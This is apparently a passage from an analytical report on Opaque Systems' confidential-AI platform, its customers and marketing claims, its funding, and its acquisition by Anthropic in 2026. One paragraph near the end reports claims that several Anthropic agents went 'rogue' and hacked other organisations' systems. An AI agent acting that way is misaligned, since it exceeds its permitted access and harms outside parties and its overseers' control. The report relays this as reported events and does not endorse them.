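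Physical attacks can extract a chip's signing key, a problem Opaque acknowledged. They are a greater concern here than for its other products because a customer who runs a model on its own premises has physical access to the hardware, and the customer is the party the developer wants to keep out. The scheme gives better protection when a third party, such as a cloud provider, holds the machines. Even then, a customer could still train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers without seeing the weights.

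### The technology from Abu Dhabi

In May 2026 Opaque bought cryptographic technology from the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi. SiliconANGLE's *Opaque buys post-quantum cryptographic AI tech from Abu Dhabi’s TII* (2026) reports that the purchase included fully homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation, two methods for training models on data that stays hidden. In multiparty computation, several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Both methods could reduce a customer's dependence on chip makers, but they are usually far slower than ordinary computing. Opaque did not say how large a model it could train this way or how long that would take.

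The purchase also included post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption and signatures designed to withstand future quantum computers. It matters for data that must stay secret for decades, since an attacker can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later, and for audit records that someone may need to verify long afterward. In June Opaque said that it and the institute were adding this protection to agent identities and signed evidence in version 3.0, and the sample record in its slides lists post-quantum keys. The open-source tools had not yet adopted it. AgenTrust still described Confidential MCP's records as signed with Ed25519, a widely used method that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge.

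## Customers, evidence and the move to Anthropic

Opaque Systems' home page listed nine organizations under the words "Trusted by": Microsoft, Anthropic, ServiceNow, Accenture, Wells Fargo, Ant Group, Encore Capital, the RiskStream Collaborative and Bloomfilter. They did not all have the same relationship with the company. Microsoft, for instance, hosted the platform in its Azure cloud and listed it in its online marketplace, so it was a supplier and a sales channel whether or not it ever used the product on its own data.

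In May 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) listed ServiceNow, Anthropic, Accenture and Encore Capital among Opaque's customers, but TechAfrica News (2026), covering the same purchase of technology from Abu Dhabi, described Opaque's dealings with all four as partnerships. A customer may be on a free trial, and a partner may be reselling the product or helping to install it, so without contract sizes it is hard to say which of the four were paying, or how much.

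| Organisation | Documented relationship with Opaque |
|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Customer, with a known use and a case study |
| Bloomfilter | Customer that built Opaque's platform into its own product |
| RiskStream Collaborative | User, with a case study on insurance fraud |
| Accenture | Described as both customer and partner, with a case study |
| Encore Capital | Described as both customer and partner |
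| Anthropic | Described as both customer and partner, later the buyer |
| Microsoft | Cloud host and sales channel |
| AMD, Nvidia | Technology partners |
| Intel | Technology partner and investor |
| Advanced Technology Research Council, Abu Dhabi | Investor, and parent of the institute that sold Opaque its cryptography |
| Ant Group, Wells Fargo | Names on the home page |

### What customers used it for

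The best-documented use is ServiceNow's help-desk agent, which draws on contract values and private financial data to answer questions about sales commissions. ServiceNow was already building it in January 2025, nine months before Opaque launched Studio, so it must have started on an earlier version of the platform. It is unclear whether the agent went into production or how often it explains commissions correctly.

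Bloomfilter, which sells software for analysing how development teams work, had a different reason to buy. It needed to persuade its own customers to let an AI system read their project data. According to OPAQUE's case study *Unlocking AI-Powered Software Development with Confidential Data*, Bloomfilter installed Opaque's confidential RAG agents from a package in Microsoft's marketplace and had pilots running within days, without rewriting its code. The first result the case study claims is "faster deals".

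In that case study, Opaque credits Bloomfilter with showing clients "architecture diagrams that proved customer data would remain private". A diagram can explain a design to a client's security team, but it can't prove what is running on a server. Attestation is designed to provide that proof, and a client who accepted the diagrams alone was trusting Bloomfilter as they would any other vendor.

The RiskStream Collaborative, a consortium of insurers, wanted to share data to detect fraud. If someone claims for the same damaged car from two insurers, each claim may look honest, and the insurers can find the duplicate only by comparing records. They are reluctant to do that because the records contain personal details and reveal their business to competitors. This is close to the two-bank problem that the Berkeley researchers had in mind for MC2, and it needs pooled analysis more than agents.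 *RiskStream Collaborative and OPAQUE Team Up to Fight Insurance Fraud* presents the work as a joint effort. Its value depends on how much fraud the pooled data exposed that the insurers would have missed separately.

The business software directory *OPAQUE Systems B2B Case Studies & Customer Successes* has four case studies, covering these three and Accenture. It has none for Encore Capital, which buys and collects unpaid consumer debts. Encore holds a great deal of personal financial data and would be a natural user, but that is a guess about its needs and doesn't show what it did with the product.

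Anthropic's relationship with Opaque before the deal is also unclear. Anthropic had co-written a design for running models in TEEs, and Opaque's slides listed it as an outside model service that customers could connect to. Either might be enough for a company to be listed as a partner without having bought anything. SiliconANGLE calls Anthropic a customer, but it is unclear what Anthropic used the product for.

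### The headline figures

Beside the customers' names, Opaque Systems advertised "results you can trust": production four to five times sooner, deployment costs up to 67 percent lower, "AI inference quality" up to three times higher and accuracy of up to 99 percent. The home page gives no baseline next to these figures, and no outside test of any of them appears to exist.

According to Channel Post MEA, the speed claim covers the move from "isolated AI experiments to production deployment". Writing software probably takes up less than half of that time. Suppose a bank needs ten months to get an agent into use, and legal and security reviews take eight of them. If attestation satisfied the reviewers at once, the project would take two months, which is five times faster. The claimed speedup is therefore possible, but only where reviews take up at least three-quarters of the schedule and reviewers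 accept attestation as sufficient. A company whose lawyers still want a contract and an audit would save much less time. In 2024, Opaque claimed nearly the same multiple for a different product, Gateway, and a different milestone.

The cost figure is harder to explain. Confidential hardware does not make a model cheaper to run, and the ETH Zurich measurements showed a small loss of throughput. A saving of two-thirds would have to come from elsewhere, such as staff time or security tools the customer no longer needs. It would also depend on whether Opaque counted its own licence fee.

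If "quality" means the share of correct answers, it could have tripled only from a baseline of a third or less. A model might do that badly if privacy rules kept it from seeing the data it needed. AMD describes such a trade-off between privacy and performance in its white paper with Opaque, and Opaque may have compared a model that had the full data with one that had masked or missing data. That comparison would fairly illustrate why companies want confidential computing, but it would not show that Opaque's platform improves a model, because the same model with the same data should give equally good answers on an ordinary server.

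The 99 percent figure has a simpler version of the same weakness, which is that a buyer can't judge it without knowing the task. Sorting support tickets into five categories with 99 percent accuracy is routine, but explaining 99 percent of disputed commissions correctly would be impressive.

### Funding and reception

In February 2026 OPAQUE (2026) announced that it had raised $24 million in a round led by Walden Catalyst, at a valuation of about $300 million including the new money. The new shares would therefore be about 8 percent of the company. According to Welcome to the Jungle, a jobs site, the two earlier rounds raised $31.5 million combined, which fits Opaque's stated total of $55.5 million. The third round came more than three and a half years after the second.

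Some of the investors had interests beyond a financial return. Intel's venture arm, which had led the first round, took part again. Intel sells processors with the TEEs that this kind of software needs. Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council joined as a "strategic partner", and three months later Opaque bought cryptography from the council's research institute. The institute also backed TRACE, the format for signed records, and supported version 3.0 of the platform. These were real commitments, but the same few organisations were investors, suppliers and endorsers, so their support is not several independent judgements. The investors' praise in the funding announcement also carries less weight because they had just bought shares.

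In the same announcement, Opaque wrote that Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Anthropic and the major cloud companies had "adopted and endorsed" confidential AI. This is a claim about the approach in general, not about Opaque's products. Nvidia and AMD build hardware for confidential AI, and Microsoft and Google rent that hardware out, all of which they could do without Opaque. Opaque also cites the research firm Gartner as calling confidential AI techniques essential for companies securing generative AI. That is a view about a category of product, not an assessment of Opaque's product.

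The trade press mostly repeated what the company told it. When Studio came out in October 2025, Security Systems News' *OPAQUE introduces OPAQUE Studio for building Confidential AI Agents* described it as a product "for accelerating the secure development of Confidential AI agents". SiliconANGLE used the same words on launch day, so both presumably took them from the press release. In February SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the funding round and described what the platform was designed to do. Such articles are useful for dates and product names but do not review the products.

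SiliconANGLE also reported chief executive Aaron Fulkerson's view that hardware-enforced rules are the only safe way to put agents into production on regulated systems. That claim is too strong, because companies also depend on access controls, human approval and sensible rules. Hardware can stop an administrator from altering a rule, but it can't make an agent with bad permissions safe.

Outside criticism was scarce and seldom addressed the platform itself. The academic attacks that broke TEEs in 2025 targeted chips that many companies use. Pogorelec's look at the Weight Custody Manifest came closer to testing something Opaque had made, and found that a demo ran on synthetic evidence. A buyer deciding on Studio or the Confidential Runtime had to rely on case studies, press releases and any trial it ran itself.

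### The deal of October 2026

The deal became public on 13 October 2026. Coker (2026) writes in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* that Anthropic had agreed to acquire Opaque and that its team would join Anthropic. Six days after the announcement, Kovacs reported that Anthropic "has acquired" the company. 三村, writing in Japan, describes a narrower deal in which Anthropic takes in Opaque's team and technology while Opaque moves towards closing its business.

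These accounts are compatible. When a large company buys a startup mainly for its engineers and their knowledge, it often does not want to run the startup's business, and the old company stops selling and winds down. The Japanese report suggests that Anthropic would not continue supporting Opaque's platform, though a customer might expect it to from the word "acquisition" alone.

The price is not public. Coker gives prices for Proofpoint's purchase of Varonis ($6.3 billion) and IonQ's purchase of Elisity (up to $1.3 billion), but not for Opaque. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the February investors, who had bought in at a $300 million valuation eight months earlier, made or lost money.

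It is also unclear when support for existing customers ends, or whether Anthropic offered them a replacement. Their systems could keep running for a while, because the platform ran in each customer's own cloud account. But attested software needs upkeep. When a cloud provider updates its firmware or the customer patches a security hole, the measurements can change, and someone has to confirm that the new values are legitimate before the verifier will accept them. Opaque did at least part of that work. A customer without a replacement would eventually have to choose between running old software and approving new measurements itself. Anyone still using Gateway, which Opaque hosted, would lose the service when Opaque stopped running it.

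The open-source projects have better prospects, and 三村 reports that they will continue. TRACE is the safest because the Linux Foundation now looks after it. Outsiders can also copy and develop Confidential MCP and Agent Manifest, but both were at an early stage, and young projects tend to depend on the few people who wrote them. If those people now work for Anthropic, the future of both projects depends largely on how much time the company lets them spend on the work.

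Coker describes the plans broadly, saying that the team will strengthen security controls across Anthropic's models and keep developing ways to improve how AI is built and secured. LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) says more specifically that Anthropic plans to protect agents' workflows with confidential computing, "et pourquoi pas" (and why not) homomorphic encryption. Opaque had bought homomorphic encryption technology in May, but the phrase reads as the journalist's speculation, and in a design paper Anthropic and Pattern Labs had judged the method too immature for running large models.

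In discussing the deal, Coker also mentions reports that several of Anthropic's agents went "rogue" in 2026 and hacked other organisations' systems. He says this showed the need for stronger guardrails, but doesn't say it led Anthropic to buy Opaque. Most of Opaque's technology would not have stopped such an agent, because a TEE does not prevent the program inside it from attacking others. The relevant part would be the fixed rules on agents' actions, which were among Opaque's newest products.

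### Privacy offers from the model developers

Model developers were also releasing their own privacy protections. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026, six weeks before the Opaque deal, and Cohere began offering Model Vault the same month. OpenAI began piloting Private Inference in November.

EFS addresses a conflict between privacy and security. Many businesses want zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. But Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of which involved credentials stolen from business customers. A thief with a valid login looks like an employee, and any single request may seem harmless. Detecting the theft requires comparing the account's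 traffic with its normal pattern, and therefore keeping a record of that traffic.

Under EFS, the data is stored in cloud infrastructure that the customer, not Anthropic, controls. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the monitoring for misuse as automated. Anthropic said it had worked on the design with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 customers in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. It planned to introduce EFS in phases, starting later that autumn. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers would get zero data retention on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

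EFS stores records with the customer, which limits who can read them afterwards, whereas Opaque's platform uses a TEE, which limits who can read a prompt while the model is processing it. A cautious bank might want both. But a TEE that hides every prompt from the model's developer also hides misuse, so confidential computing on its own worsens the conflict between privacy and misuse detection.

One possible solution is to run the misuse detector inside the TEE and let it send out only alerts. The customer would then need to know what triggers an alert and how much text it includes, because a detector that forwarded whole conversations would undo the privacy. Attestation could show that the agreed detector was running rather than a more intrusive one. Coker does not mention such a plan when describing the Opaque deal.

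### Whether the check is still independent

In June 2026 Opaque said it wanted to make "independent AI verification" an open standard, so that a company could prove what its AI had done "instead of asking customers and regulators to take its word for it". Less than four months later it agreed to join Anthropic, whose model appears in the sample TRACE record. One objection is that a model provider should not own the tool that customers use to check model providers. There is also a commercial concern, because Opaque's platform worked with other developers' models too, and a bank using those models might not want its agents to depend on software from its supplier's rival.

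The evidence has always come from the AMD, Intel or Nvidia hardware that signs the attestation report, not from Opaque. Anthropic cannot forge that signature any more than Opaque could. A customer can run its own verifier, and anyone can read the code of Confidential MCP.

This answer covers the signature, but customers also have to trust whoever writes the approved program and decides which measurements belong on the approved list. Anthropic has a model of its own to favour, which Opaque did not when it did that work. Open code, as with TRACE and Confidential MCP, reduces the problem if outsiders read it. For the commercial platform, the question may soon not matter, since Opaque would have no independent product to sell after closing its business.

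Ownership by Anthropic could also help extend attestation to the servers that run Claude, which Opaque could not do from outside. When a customer's agent called Claude, the customer's attestation did not cover those servers. Only Anthropic can run them inside TEEs and let customers verify them before sending a prompt. If it did, customers could check which program was handling their data instead of relying on a contract. Anthropic would still have written that program, so customers would need outside auditors to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measurement in the attestation report.
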